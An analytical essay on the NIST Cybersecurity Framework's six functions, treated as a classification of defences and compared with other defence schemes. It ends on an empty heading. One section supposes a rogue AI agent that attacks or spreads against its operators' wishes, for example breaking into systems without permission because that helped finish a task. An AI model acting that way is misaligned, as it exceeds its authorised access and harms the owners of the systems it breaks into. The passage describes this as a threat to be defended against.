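# The functions of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework as a classification of defences, and how they fit an AI attacker

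## What is the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, and what do its six functions name?

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) is a voluntary guide to managing cybersecurity risk, the harm an organization may suffer through attacks on its computers, networks and data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, wrote it with industry and updates it. Its core is a list of 106 results an organization might want from its defences, such as knowing which computers it owns or having backups that work. NIST groups these results under six verbs, which it calls functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover.

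The verbs have spread much further than the list. In February 2023, when there were still five of them, Cherilyn Pascoe, who led the CSF program at NIST, said at a webinar that they had "really become the definition for cybersecurity" and that policies and standards around the world contained them (Federal News Network). *The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0*, the current edition, calls the list a "taxonomy of high-level cybersecurity outcomes" (NIST, 2024). A taxonomy is a classification, so we can ask what it covers and what it leaves out.

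### How five verbs became six

The CSF originated in *Executive Order 13636*, which Barack Obama signed on 12 February 2013. He cited repeated intrusions into critical infrastructure, meaning systems so vital that their loss would do debilitating harm to national security, the economy or public health. He gave the director of NIST 240 days to publish a preliminary framework and a year to finish it, with instructions to use existing voluntary standards as far as possible. He gave no agency new power to regulate. The CSF still refers readers to other standards for detailed instructions, and adoption is still voluntary unless a government makes it compulsory through its own policies.

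NIST asked the public for ideas, received more than 240 responses, and held a series of workshops. NIST's *DRAFT Outline*, dated 1 July 2013, lists the functions as Know, Prevent, Detect, Respond and Recover. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Development Overview*, a set of slides on the same outline, defines Know as coming to understand which systems need protection and which matter most to the organization's mission. Prevent covers choosing actions that protect the organization adequately.

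NIST changed two of those names in less than a month. It held its third workshop from 10 to 12 July at the University of California, San Diego. According to NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Overview*, a later set of slides, participants supported the five functions but suggested changing Know to Identify and Prevent to Protect, and NIST accepted both suggestions. NIST's *Update on the Development of the Cybersecurity Framework* (2013), dated 24 July, credits the change to stakeholders but does not give their reasons.

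The change from Prevent to Protect matters because "Prevent" implies stopping an attack, while "Protect" can also cover safeguards that let an intruder in but keep the damage small. Version 1.0 of NIST's *Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2014) includes the ability to limit or contain the impact of an event in its definition of Protect. However, the definition of Prevent already included the phrase "adequate protection", so the new label may simply have fitted the function's contents better.

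Participants in San Diego also complained that the order of the functions looked like a sequence of steps. NIST responded in version 1.0 that the functions do not form a serial path and that an organization can perform them all at once.

Version 1.0 came out on 12 February 2014, exactly a year after the order. That December, Congress put NIST's role into law with the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act. Version 1.1, NIST's *Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2018), followed on 16 April 2018. It kept the five functions and added, among other things, a category for risks from suppliers.

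The larger revision began in 2022. In a concept paper of 19 January 2023, NIST (2023) proposed a sixth function, Govern, and warned that some of the changes it was considering might affect compatibility with version 1.1. In a letter of March 2023, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) reported that some firms and associations expected Govern to add value, while one company objected that governance was "already threaded throughout the Framework" and that a separate function would be "an invitation to regulation".

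The company was largely right about the first point, since most of the change gave existing material a more prominent place. According to NIST's published list of where the old items went, four categories (Business Environment, Governance, Risk Management Strategy and Supply Chain Risk Management) moved from Identify to Govern. When it announced the finished version, NIST (2024) explained that senior leaders should weigh cybersecurity alongside other major risks to the enterprise, such as finance and reputation.

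NIST published version 2.0 on 26 February 2024. It dropped the old title, *Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity*, because the CSF now addresses every kind of organization, from small schools to large corporations. Version 2.0 is still in use, and NIST (2026) was taking comments on a further guide to it until May 2026.

### Reading one line of the Core

The list, which NIST calls the Core, has three levels. Each function contains categories, and each category contains subcategories, which are the individual results. One subcategory, PR.DS-11, reads in full: "Backups of data are created, protected, maintained, and tested." PR stands for the function Protect, DS for the category Data Security, and 11 is the subcategory's number.

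The number is a little misleading. Data Security has only four lines, numbered 01, 02, 10 and 11, because NIST leaves a gap wherever it has moved or merged an item from version 1.1. In that version, the line on backups belonged to another Protect category, which NIST has since broken up. The other three lines cover data in storage, data crossing a network, and data in use.

PR.DS-11 describes an outcome without specifying how often to make backups, what software to use, or who is responsible. NIST says the Core is not a checklist of actions, and a village school and a bank can work towards PR.DS-11 in very different ways. For practical advice, Informative References link each outcome to existing standards, including NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, and Implementation Examples suggest concrete steps. In a plain-language overview guide, NIST (2024) recommends keeping at least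 one frequently updated set of backups offline to protect it from ransomware, which is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

NIST also states that the subcategories are not exhaustive. In version 1.0, it told users they could add their own categories and subcategories to address their risks. So a defence's absence from the Core does not mean that NIST has judged against it.

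### What each function covers

Under **Govern (GV)**, the organization sets its strategy, expectations and policy for cybersecurity risk, communicates them, and monitors them. This includes stating its risk appetite and tolerance, meaning how much risk the leadership will accept (GV.RM-02), and providing resources that match the strategy (GV.RR-03). Ten of Govern's 31 subcategories deal with suppliers, for example knowing which ones are critical (GV.SC-04) and writing security requirements into their contracts (GV.SC-05).

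**Identify (ID)** means that the organization understands its current risks. Much of the work is making lists and assessing what is on them. The subcategories include inventories of hardware (ID.AM-01), a checked record of vulnerabilities in the organization's assets (ID.RA-01), and threat intelligence, or information about attackers and their methods, from groups that share it (ID.RA-02). The functions overlap in several places. For example, keeping an incident response plan up to date belongs to Identify (ID.IM-04), but carrying it out belongs to Respond.

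**Protect (PR)** covers the safeguards themselves. NIST defines it to include lowering both the likelihood and the impact of an attack. Under PR.AA-05, the organization controls who may do what on its systems and gives each user only the access the job requires (the principle of least privilege). PR.PS-02 covers maintaining, replacing and removing software, which includes installing security updates. PR.PS-05 covers stopping unauthorized software from running.

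**Detect (DE)** covers finding and analysing possible attacks. The organization monitors its networks for potentially adverse events (DE.CM-01) and combines information from several sources (DE.AE-03). Under the last subcategory, DE.AE-08, it declares an incident once adverse events meet criteria it set beforehand.

**Respond (RS)** covers the actions an organization takes once it has detected an incident. The organization carries out its response plan with the relevant outside parties (RS.MA-01), works out what happened and its root cause (RS.AN-03), and notifies the people who need to know (RS.CO-02).

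**Recover (RC)** means restoring whatever the incident affected. Before restoring anything, the organization checks that its backups are sound (RC.RP-03), since an intruder may have tampered with them. Afterwards it confirms that systems are working normally again (RC.RP-05) and declares the recovery over (RC.RP-06).

NIST draws the functions as a wheel with Govern at the centre. Actions under Govern, Identify, Protect and Detect should be continuous. Actions under Respond and Recover should be ready at all times and happen when an incident occurs.

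The subcategories are spread unevenly. The table gives the number in each category.

| Function | Categories, with the number of subcategories in each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Organizational Context (5), Risk Management Strategy (7), Roles, Responsibilities, and Authorities (4), Policy (2), Oversight (3), Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management (10) | 31 |
| Identify | Asset Management (7), Risk Assessment (10), Improvement (4) | 21 |
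| Protect | Identity Management, Authentication, and Access Control (6), Awareness and Training (2), Data Security (4), Platform Security (6), Technology Infrastructure Resilience (4) | 22 |
| Detect | Continuous Monitoring (5), Adverse Event Analysis (6) | 11 |
| Respond | Incident Management (5), Incident Analysis (4), Incident Response Reporting and Communication (2), Incident Mitigation (2) | 13 |
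| Recover | Incident Recovery Plan Execution (6), Incident Recovery Communication (2) | 8 |
| All six | 22 categories | 106 |

Govern, Identify and Protect together hold 74 of the 106 subcategories, or 70 percent. Respond has 13, and most of those concern running the response, investigating, and informing others. Only two concern containing and eradicating the incident, and they are among the shortest in the Core. RS.MI-01 is "Incidents are contained" and RS.MI-02 is "Incidents are eradicated".

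Containment means stopping an intrusion from spreading, and eradication means removing every trace of the intruder. Suppose an attacker has taken over an employee's laptop with a stolen password. The security team contains the intrusion by cutting the laptop off from the network and blocking the account. It then eradicates the intrusion by wiping the laptop, changing the password, and searching for any other account or hidden program the attacker left behind. Each job can take a team days, and each has one line in the Core. Version 1.1 had a third line in the same category, on newly found vulnerabilities, which NIST has since moved to Identify.

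The counts measure how finely NIST has divided each subject. NIST warns that the size of a function or category does not imply its importance, and a short line can stand for an expensive programme. An organization that works through the Core line by line will find ten prompts about its suppliers and one about stopping an intruder from spreading.

### Profiles, Tiers and posture

The Core is the same for every organization, so NIST provides Organizational Profiles to describe a particular organization's cybersecurity posture, meaning what it has in place and prioritizes, taken as a whole. An Organizational Profile uses the Core's outcomes to describe the organization's current posture, its target posture, or both.

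Two hospitals can both use the CSF and have very different postures. For example, one has spent its money on strict access controls and has never tested its backups. The other has looser controls, but has rehearsed running its wards without computers and can rebuild its main systems in two days. The same 106 subcategories apply to both, so they share a classification. The functions provide the vocabulary, and each hospital can use it in a Profile to describe its own posture. When people speak of a "Protect posture" or a "Recover posture", they are using the name of a function for something that NIST would put in a Profile.

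NIST suggests five steps for working with Profiles:

1. Decide what the Profile is to cover, which may be the whole organization or only, say, ransomware attacks on its financial systems.
2. Gather the relevant policies, priorities and requirements.
3. Write the Current Profile and the Target Profile.
4. Compare them and turn the gaps into a plan with priorities.
5. Carry out the plan, and update the Profile.

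A group of organizations can also share a Profile, which NIST calls a Community Profile. It sets a baseline for a sector, technology or type of threat, and members can adapt it into their own targets. NIST lists draft or finished versions for manufacturing, semiconductor production, ransomware and genomic data, and in December 2025 it added a draft for AI, the Cyber AI Profile.

Tiers separately rate how rigorously an organization governs and manages its cybersecurity risk, as Partial, Risk Informed, Repeatable or Adaptive. At Tier 1 the organization handles risk case by case and may have no process for sharing security information internally. At Tier 4 it monitors risk in near real time and keeps adjusting its practices. Tiers began in the July 2013 outline as three Implementation Levels, which were meant to show an organization's maturity. By version 1.0, NIST stated that Tiers "do not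 represent maturity levels" and that success depends on reaching the outcomes in the Target Profile. A high Tier is therefore evidence of careful management, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the defences stop, and an organization could manage its risks carefully and still have chosen the wrong defences.

### Three ways of defending that the CSF does not name

NIST defines the functions in terms of the defending organization's strategy, risks, safeguards, assets and operations. People also defend against attacks in ways that the functions don't name. Three of these matter for judging the classification, and a single ransomware gang can illustrate all three.

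*Interdiction* is acting against the attacker or its infrastructure to stop, delay or destroy it before it reaches its goal. The police do this when they seize the servers the gang uses to command the computers it has infected. The computers may still be infected, but the gang can no longer direct them from those servers.

*Chokepoint denial* is refusing an attacker something it needs at the few places that supply it. The gang collects its ransom in cryptocurrency and has to change it into ordinary money somewhere. If the main exchanges refuse to handle its funds, the gang will find it harder to profit from the attack, even if the break-in succeeded. Providers can also refuse an attacker computing power, an email account or access to an AI model.

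Interdiction and chokepoint denial can be hard to tell apart. Interdiction takes away something the attacker already has, while chokepoint denial withholds something the attacker still has to obtain. A hosting company that shuts down a server the attacker is renting does some of both.

*Consequence absorption* means limiting, bearing and repairing the damage from a successful attack. A hospital absorbs the consequences of ransomware when its staff switch to paper records, its ambulances take patients elsewhere, its insurer covers part of the cost, and its technicians rebuild the systems over the following weeks. The nearest standard terms are resilience and consequence management.

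None of the three phrases appears in version 2.0 of the CSF, but the framework may cover parts of what they describe under other names. For instance, "resilience" appears in the title of a Protect category, and Recover is about restoring systems. A missing word proves little, so we have to compare the subcategories with actual defences to see how much of each idea the Core contains.

### The AI agent as attacker

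The Core also mentions internal and external threats, in ID.RA-03, but its subcategories do not distinguish between attackers such as a teenage hacker, a criminal gang and a foreign intelligence service. In version 2.0, NIST treats artificial intelligence as a technology that organizations use and as a source of risk for them to manage, not as an attacker that breaks into other people's computers.

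An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on other systems without a person approving each step. An ordinary chatbot can explain to a criminal how to search a network for weak passwords, but an agent can run the search, try the passwords, log in, look around, and choose what to do next.

Such an agent can be an attacker in two different situations. In one, people direct it. A criminal or a government picks the victim and the purpose, and the agent does some or most of the work. An agent that an outsider has hijacked also belongs here, because a person is directing it. Every attack of this kind has a person behind it who wants something and who can often be bargained with or deterred, and sometimes arrested.

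In the other situation, the attacker is a *rogue AI agent*, one that attacks or spreads against the wishes of everyone responsible for it, including the company that built it, whoever is running it, and the user who gave it a task. Even an agent with a harmless assignment can fit this definition. It might break into a system without permission because that helped it finish the task, though nobody responsible wanted it to. There is no human employer to arrest or deter, but the agent still has to run on somebody's computers and may need accounts, passwords or money to keep going.

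## Do the functions sort defences cleanly?

NIST calls the Core a taxonomy. A taxonomy can go wrong if its classes overlap, leave things out, or are based on different principles. A library with shelves for "novels", "French books" and "large books" would have all three problems. A large French novel would belong on every shelf, a small German dictionary would belong on none, and the shelves would mix genre, language and size.

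The six functions have all three faults to some degree. They overlap in many places, but this causes a careful user little trouble. The gap in coverage is more serious, because NIST describes everything from the standpoint of the organization under attack and includes the attacker only as a threat to record.

### Overlaps in the Core itself

Backups are the clearest case of a defence that fits two functions. NIST lists them under Protect (PR.DS-11), which is consistent with its definition of Protect because that includes lowering the impact of an attack. But people use backups to restore data after it has been damaged, which falls under Recover.

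The framework puts incident response plans under Identify (ID.IM-04), although organizations carry them out under Respond. This placement is odd, because the plans set out who will do what during an attack, while Identify is for understanding risks.

The border between Respond and Recover is also blurred. The framework lists applying the criteria for starting recovery under Respond (RS.MA-05), and the first outcome under Recover (RC.RP-01) takes effect once the response team has started the recovery. But deciding when to start is as much about recovery as about response.

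Some lines in different functions nearly repeat each other. Under Govern, an organization does due diligence before it enters a formal relationship with a supplier (GV.SC-06). Under Identify, it assesses critical suppliers before it buys from them (ID.RA-10). Under Detect, it estimates the impact and scope of adverse events (DE.AE-04), and under Respond, it estimates the magnitude of an incident (RS.AN-08). An adverse event becomes an incident only when someone declares it one. That declaration separates the two estimates, though the same analyst may make both from the same data.

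NIST moved some outcomes from one function to another in version 2.0. Protect had 39 subcategories in version 1.1. Going by NIST's list of withdrawn items, seven of them now belong wholly to other functions, and seven more are split between Protect and other functions. Destroying old data moved from Protect to Identify, where it is part of managing assets through their life cycles (ID.AM-08). Scanning for vulnerabilities moved from Detect to Identify, and making sure that staff know their part in a response moved from Respond to Protect, where it counts as training. Yet NIST says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (last updated in August 2026) that it removed no content and that version 2.0 includes the meaning of everything in version 1.1. If an outcome can change function and keep its meaning, we learn rather little about it from its function.

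NIST still says, as it did in version 1.0, that the functions run concurrently and not in sequence, and it now adds that their order does not reflect importance. Recover, for example, does not come last because it matters least. Neither point settles which function backups belong to. If anything, the first makes that harder to decide, since time would be the most natural way to tell the functions apart.

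A better defence of the Core is that it sorts outcomes, not controls, which are the specific measures people install or carry out. "Good backups exist" (PR.DS-11) and "somebody checked the backups before using them" (RC.RP-03) are different outcomes, and each has one code. NIST expects that an organization may need many controls to reach one subcategory, and that one policy requirement may partly address numerous subcategories. On this view, the overlaps appear when people use the six functions to sort products, budgets or teams, but people do this so often that the problem is still worth understanding.

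### How NIST sorts incident response

NIST had to apply the functions in detail when it rewrote its incident response guide, SP 800-61, as a Community Profile. The 2012 edition had a cycle of four phases. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) replaced the cycle with the six functions in the third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*. They explain that in 2012 incidents were relatively rare and a separate team could usually finish its work within a day or two, but that incidents are now frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months.

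| Phase in the 2012 edition | Functions in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detection and analysis | Detect, Identify (Improvement category) |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond, Recover, Identify (Improvement category) |
| Post-incident activity | Identify (Improvement category) |

Identify appears in every row because NIST put all the lessons an organization learns into one Identify category, Improvement. Version 1.1 had separate categories for improving response and recovery. A category that applies throughout an incident suits Nelson and his co-authors, who want teams to share lessons as soon as they learn them instead of waiting for a meeting at the end. But it also means a response team reviewing its own mistakes is officially doing Identify work.

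Nelson and colleagues also gave each line of the Core a high, medium or low priority for incident response. High means that the line is a core incident response activity for most organizations. All 32 subcategories under Detect, Respond and Recover are high, as are seven of the 74 under Govern, Identify and Protect. Six of those seven are in Identify, including threat intelligence (ID.RA-02) and the response plan. The seventh is in Protect and covers backups (PR.DS-11).

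Several measures, such as decoys, appear under more than one function. A decoy is a fake file, account or machine that no honest user has a reason to touch, so anyone who touches it is probably an intruder. Nelson and colleagues suggest decoys for identifying threats (ID.RA-03), monitoring what people do on the network (DE.CM-03), and studying an intruder's behaviour during an investigation (RS.AN-03). They also mention isolating an unhealthy computer under both Detect and Respond, and notifying people affected by a data breach under both Respond and Recover.

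Incident Mitigation, the Respond category for stopping an incident from spreading, has a stranger entry. Some organizations steer an intruder into a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where they can watch what the intruder does. Nelson and his co-authors warn that this delays containment and can be dangerous, and they advise consulting the legal department first. The Core has no class for deceiving an attacker, and the closest category for this kind of deception is Incident Mitigation, even though the deception delays containment.

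The guide is still usable. It uses the functions because they are a common taxonomy already in wide use, and because they lead readers to the other resources NIST has linked to each line. It also recommends that organizations use whichever model of incident response suits them best.

### Ten controls against one ransomware attack

Suppose criminals buy the stolen password of a clerk at a wholesale company. The company requires a second login check, such as a code from a phone, so the password alone doesn't get them in. They break in instead through an unpatched flaw in the server that staff use for remote access, and spend five days exploring while the company's logs record their movements. On the fifth day one of them opens a decoy folder, which alerts an analyst, who declares an incident.

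The criminals lock the main file server before anyone can stop them, but they can't reach the finance systems, which are on a separate network. The company's team follows its written response plan. The team closes the flaw in the remote access server, applies its criteria for starting recovery, rebuilds the file server from offline backups, and checks that the server works.

The table shows where each control belongs. A control counts as fitting an additional function if NIST's wording in the Core or the incident response guide supports that.

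| Control | Main place in the Core | Also fits |
|---|---|---|
| Second login check | Protect (PR.AA-03) | |
| Separate network for finance | Protect (PR.IR-01) | |
| Collecting logs | Protect (PR.PS-04) | Detect |
| Decoy folder | Detect (DE.CM-03) | Identify, Respond |
| Declaring the incident | Detect (DE.AE-08) | |
| Written response plan | Identify (ID.IM-04) | Respond |
| Closing the flaw in the server | Protect (PR.PS-02) | Respond, Recover |
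| Criteria for starting recovery | Respond (RS.MA-05) | Recover |
| Offline backups | Protect (PR.DS-11) | Recover |
| Checking the rebuilt server | Recover (RC.RP-05) | |

Six of the ten controls fit more than one function. That share depends on the choice of controls, and a list of passwords, locks and access rules would show hardly any overlap. The reasons these six overlap are more informative than the share.

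One group prepares the logs, the plan and the backups before an incident, and another group uses them during it. NIST classifies all three by their preparation.

Fixing the flaw in the server falls under more than one function for another reason. The work is the same whenever the company does it, but its classification depends on the timing. Installing the update a month earlier would have been maintenance, under Protect. During the incident it counts as eradication, under Respond, because Nelson and colleagues say that RS.MI-02 includes fixing every vulnerability the intruder exploited. They also list installing patches among the tasks of Recover.

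The wholesaler's managing director might ask how much the company spends on each function. If the security manager counts backups under Protect, as NIST does, spending on Recover looks tiny, although the company could not have recovered without backups. A competitor with the same ten controls might count backups under Recover and report a very different balance. The two companies would agree at the level of subcategories, because both would list backups under PR.DS-11. Comparisons by function alone are therefore unreliable unless everybody files borderline items the same way.

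### Mixed principles

NIST groups outcomes by several different principles, which helps explain overlaps like these. Detect, Respond and Recover follow the stages of an incident. Identify groups outcomes by what the organization knows, Protect by means (safeguards), and Govern by the level at which people make decisions. Within Govern, the supply chain category is defined by its subject, suppliers, and covers them at every stage through response and recovery (GV.SC-08).

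A measure can then qualify for two functions for different reasons. A contract that requires a supplier to report break-ins is governance because of who signs it, and it helps with detection because of its purpose. NIST's own summary similarly puts Govern in two groups. Govern, Identify and Protect help prevent and prepare for incidents, while Govern, Detect, Respond and Recover help discover and manage them.

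This may still have been a sensible choice. NIST says it arranged the Core to make sense to the people who put risk management into practice, and a head of security probably thinks in terms of policies, inventories, safeguards and incidents. A logically pure scheme would be less useful to such people if they found it unnatural.

### The organization's boundary

The Core's functions are so broad that it is hard to think of a purely internal defence that fits none of them. NIST defines the contents of Protect as "safeguards to manage the organization's cybersecurity risks", which describes almost any measure an organization takes on its own behalf. Some defences may be missing from the subcategories, but that is not much of an objection, since NIST does not present the subcategories as exhaustive.

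NIST defines the functions by the organization's own risks, assets and operations. Even under Detect, the organization monitors its own assets. The attacker comes in mostly under Risk Assessment, where the organization collects threat intelligence and records both the threats and how likely they are to exploit its weaknesses (ID.RA-04). No subcategory describes a change in the attacker's position, such as losing a server or running out of money.

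The same limit shows in what an organization may do about a risk. ID.RA-05 names the ingredients as threats, vulnerabilities, likelihoods and impacts. Nelson and colleagues then list four possible responses:

- to accept the risk as it is
- to mitigate it, by removing vulnerabilities or adding controls
- to transfer it, by sharing some of the consequences with another party
- to avoid it, by eliminating whatever the attacker could have attacked

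All four change the organization's exposure to the threat without reducing the threat itself, as getting the criminals arrested would.

NIST says the functions apply equally to assets that somebody else operates for the organization, so the boundary does not depend on who owns an asset. If the wholesaler keeps its customer records on a cloud company's computers, those computers are inside the boundary, while the criminals' computers are outside it.

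Respond also extends a little beyond the organization. The incident response guide tells organizations to notify the police where their plan calls for it, and to consider letting their internet provider act automatically against certain attacks. Nelson and colleagues add that when defenders share good ways of detecting an attack, attackers get a lower return on what they spent developing it. But the outcomes in the Core are that the organization has notified or shared (RS.CO-02 and RS.CO-03), and no outcome covers what the police then do.

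This is arguably the right scope for NIST's purpose, because a list of desired outcomes for a company should contain outcomes the company can bring about. A wholesaler cannot raid a gang, and in most countries it would be illegal for it to hack the gang's servers in return. Nelson and his co-authors write that organizations have "no direct control" over their adversaries' tactics and techniques.

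That argument is convincing for companies, but less so when governments or researchers use the six functions to classify all cyber defence. If a police force adopted the CSF, its Profile would cover its own payroll system and evidence database. The Profile would have no place for an operation to seize a ransomware gang's servers, even though that operation might protect thousands of companies. Someone who tried to list every possible defence under the six functions, and then looked for functions with few defences, would not notice that this one was missing.

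### Sounil Yu's Cyber Defense Matrix

Other schemes deal with one or more of these faults. Sounil Yu's *Cyber Defense Matrix* (2022) aims to remove the overlaps. As chief security scientist at Bank of America, Yu had trouble working out what security start-ups' products did. His matrix is a grid with the five functions of version 1.1 across the top and five kinds of asset down the side: devices, networks, applications, data and users. Each product must go into exactly one of the 25 boxes, which Yu says are mutually exclusive and together exhaustive.

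To make the functions exclusive, Yu borrows the American military phrases "left of boom" and "right of boom", which originally referred to a roadside bomb. For Yu, the boom is the successful exploitation of a weakness. Identify and Protect come before it, and Detect, Respond and Recover come after. The order of the functions therefore matters to him, since each presupposes the one before, whereas NIST denies that the order means anything. He also counts only a product's primary purpose. A firewall, which filters traffic between networks, may help to protect data and devices too, but he classifies it under protecting networks.

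This settles many hard cases. Closing a flaw is always Protect, even during an incident, because its purpose is to prevent the next break-in. Vulnerability scanning is now always Identify. Yu complained that version 1.1 put what was really one activity under both Identify (ID.RA-1) and Detect (DE.CM-8). In version 2.0 NIST merged the Detect line into the Identify one, so at least some of its changes have made the functions tidier.

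Yu's rules lead to some surprising placements. He puts intrusion detection systems under Protect because he thinks they merely log suspicious traffic, and that detection begins when a person judges an alert. He puts backups under Recover because people use them after the boom. But people also use logs after the boom, and he leaves those under Protect, arguing that recording events does not by itself lead to a decision about whether to respond. By the same reasoning, backups would not belong under Recover, because storing a copy does not by itself restore anything. Yu gives one answer for each case, but another careful person could apply his rules and get a different one.

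The matrix's main advantage over the CSF is its list of assets. Defenders using it have to consider every function for every kind of asset, whereas Yu found that version 1.1 of the CSF names no particular kinds under Respond and Recover. However, he wrote before Govern was added, and he concedes that the matrix has trouble with building systems securely, since it assumes that the asset already exists. He also had difficulty separating devices from applications, and ended up counting bought software as part of the device it runs on.

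Yu also adds layers to the grid for assets that belong to suppliers, customers, employees and attackers. The attackers' layer includes botnets (networks of hijacked computers), malicious software and stolen data. He puts all the defences in that layer, such as threat intelligence and decoys, under Identify, and points out that nobody wants to protect an attacker's assets. More generally, I think functions such as Protect and Recover make sense only for assets that the defender wants to preserve, and not for a server that the defender wants switched off.

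### The courses-of-action matrix

In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) started their analysis with the attacker. They worked at Lockheed Martin, a US defence contractor that faced patient, well-funded intruders. They objected that conventional tools focus on the vulnerability part of risk, and that traditional incident response assumes the intrusion has already succeeded.

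Their scheme divides an intrusion into seven phases, which they call a kill chain: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. For each phase the defender asks which of six things it could do to the attacker, and the verbs come from US military doctrine:

- detect the attacker's activity
- deny access, for example by closing the flaw the attacker needs
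- disrupt an action in progress, as when antivirus software stops a malicious program from installing itself
- degrade the attack by making it slow or inefficient
- deceive the attacker, for example with a decoy
- destroy the attacker's means of attack

The advantage over the CSF is that a defender can see several chances to stop the same intrusion before it does harm. In the wholesaler's case, the criminals had to get through every phase, so the company could have stopped them at any one. Deception also has its own class.

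The matrix poorly covers everything that comes after a successful attack, and it has no place for policy, budgets or inventories. When the cloud company AWS adapted the matrix for its customers, it added columns for contain, respond and restore.

AWS's version has no column for destroy. Hutchins and his co-authors left that column empty in their own worked example, understandably, since private companies have few lawful ways to destroy anything of an attacker's. *Intelligence-Driven Incident Response*, O'Reilly's handbook for response teams, still lists destroy as an action, but the same chapter has a section titled "Finishing Is Not Hacking Back". So this scheme does centre on the attacker, though in practice defenders take most of their actions against the attacker inside their own networks.

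### MITRE D3FEND

MITRE, a US non-profit, publishes D3FEND, a catalogue of defensive techniques, and ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. D3FEND has seven top-level classes: Model, Harden, Detect, Isolate, Deceive, Evict and Restore. MITRE describes each defensive technique by the digital object it works on, such as a file, a running program or a login credential. Because ATT&CK's techniques involve the same objects, a defender can look up which defences are relevant to a particular attack.

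D3FEND is strongest where the Core has the least detail. The Core's two short lines on containing and eradicating an incident (RS.MI-01 and RS.MI-02) correspond roughly to D3FEND's Isolate and Evict, and MITRE lists many specific techniques under each. Separating the finance network in advance and cutting off an infected laptop during an attack both come under Isolate, so D3FEND avoids the CSF's problem with timing.

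MITRE's classification covers only technical measures. It leaves out staff training, supplier contracts, telling customers about a breach and deciding how much risk to accept, and it would be of little use to a board of directors. It does extend outside the organization in one respect, because Evict includes getting an attacker's domain name taken down.

### Effects on the adversary in SP 800-160

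NIST has a vocabulary of its own for what a defence does to an attack. It is in SP 800-160 Volume 2 Revision 1, a 2021 guide for engineers on building systems that keep working under attack. NIST points CSF users to that guide for its definition of resiliency, but the Core has no matching set of terms. There are five broad effects, with narrower ones inside them:

| Effect | What the defence does | Narrower effects |
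|---|---|---|
| Redirect | Steers the attack away from what matters | deter, divert, deceive |
| Preclude | Keeps the attack from having any impact | expunge, preempt, negate |
| Impede | Makes the attack harder or slower | contain, degrade, delay, exert |
| Limit | Restricts the damage of a successful attack | shorten, reduce |
| Expose | Shows the defender what is going on | detect, scrutinize, reveal |

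"Exert" means forcing the attacker to spend more effort. An engineer can use the list to say that a measure will add three days to the attacker's work but not stop it, which the six functions can't easily express. The list also includes damage limitation, which the courses-of-action matrix lacks.

This list sorts defences less cleanly than the CSF, because one technique can have several effects, and that overlap is intentional. A decoy, for example, both diverts the attacker and exposes it. The list also has no equivalent of Govern. NIST describes the effects in terms of the adversary, but engineers produce them by designing the organization's own system.

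### The same defences under five schemes

The table places six defences in each scheme. Some placements are a matter of judgement, particularly in the columns for the courses-of-action matrix and SP 800-160.

| Defence | CSF | Yu | Courses of action | D3FEND | SP 800-160 effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a known flaw | Protect | Protect | Deny | Harden | Preclude |
| Decoy folder | Detect, also Identify and Respond | Identify (attackers' layer) | Deceive | Deceive | Redirect, Expose |
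| Cutting off an infected laptop | Respond | Respond | Disrupt | Isolate | Impede |
| Offline backups | Protect | Recover | none | Restore | Limit |
| Taking down an attacker's domain name | none | none | Disrupt | Evict | Impede |
| Setting the security budget | Govern | none | none | none | none |

In the last two rows, only the CSF has a class for the directors' decision about money, which determines how much of everything else the organization can afford, while only the schemes that sort defences by what happens to the attack or the attacker have a class for the takedown. NIST recommends using the CSF together with a threat framework, its term for a model of how attackers proceed, and gives Lockheed Martin's kill chain and ATT&CK as examples. That is good advice for a company choosing its safeguards, but a model of the attacker's steps does not cover who outside the company could interrupt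 them, or how.

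## Does a good score on the functions mean fewer or smaller losses?

An untidy classification can still be a good guide if organizations that do well under its headings suffer less from attacks. Nobody appears to have published a study that tests this for the six functions. There is reasonable evidence that some individual controls, most of them in Protect, reduce incidents, but much of it comes from insurers and security vendors. It is easier to show that organizations use the CSF or score well on it, but we can't infer from either that they lose less.

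### Who uses the framework

The US government has spent years trying to find out how widely organizations use the CSF. It divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, such as energy and water, each with at least one lead federal agency. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed what those agencies knew. According to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, officials thought figures were hard to collect because using the CSF is voluntary. A trade association and some universities had also tried to measure its use, but none could say how widely a whole sector had adopted it.

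GAO's 2020 follow-up, also titled *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, found that only two of nine lead agencies had methods for measuring adoption and that two more had begun developing them. The auditors also interviewed 12 organizations from six sectors. All 12 used the CSF at least partly, and they reported varying amounts of improvement. According to the news site HSToday, Department of Transportation officials doubted that a voluntary survey would help, because the organizations that share information do not represent their sector.

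According to GAO, by February 2022 lead agencies had determined the extent of CSF adoption in three of the 16 sectors and had started to do so in four. In five sectors, they had identified improvements from using the CSF or taken steps to identify them. The most concrete result GAO reported came from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which found that 146 water utilities had increased their use of recommended controls by about 32 percent. Those utilities had asked for a technical assessment, so they were probably more interested in security than most. The figure also measures the use of controls rather than the number of attacks.

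*The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) looks instead at what firms buy. It uses a commercial database of the security products installed at firms' sites and assigns the products to the five functions of version 1.1. In 2022 nearly every site had a product for at least one function, but 39 percent covered two functions, 21 percent three, 10 percent four, and only 2 percent all five.

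Hajizada and colleagues find this troubling, though they concede that the database may miss some products. I think it is weak evidence of how many organizations follow the CSF, because NIST lists outcomes, not products. A firm can meet many of the outcomes under Respond with trained staff and a rehearsed plan. The choice of function for each product is also debatable. They put software that gathers and analyses logs under Respond, whereas NIST puts combining information from several sources under Detect (DE.AE-03).

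### How inspectors general score federal agencies

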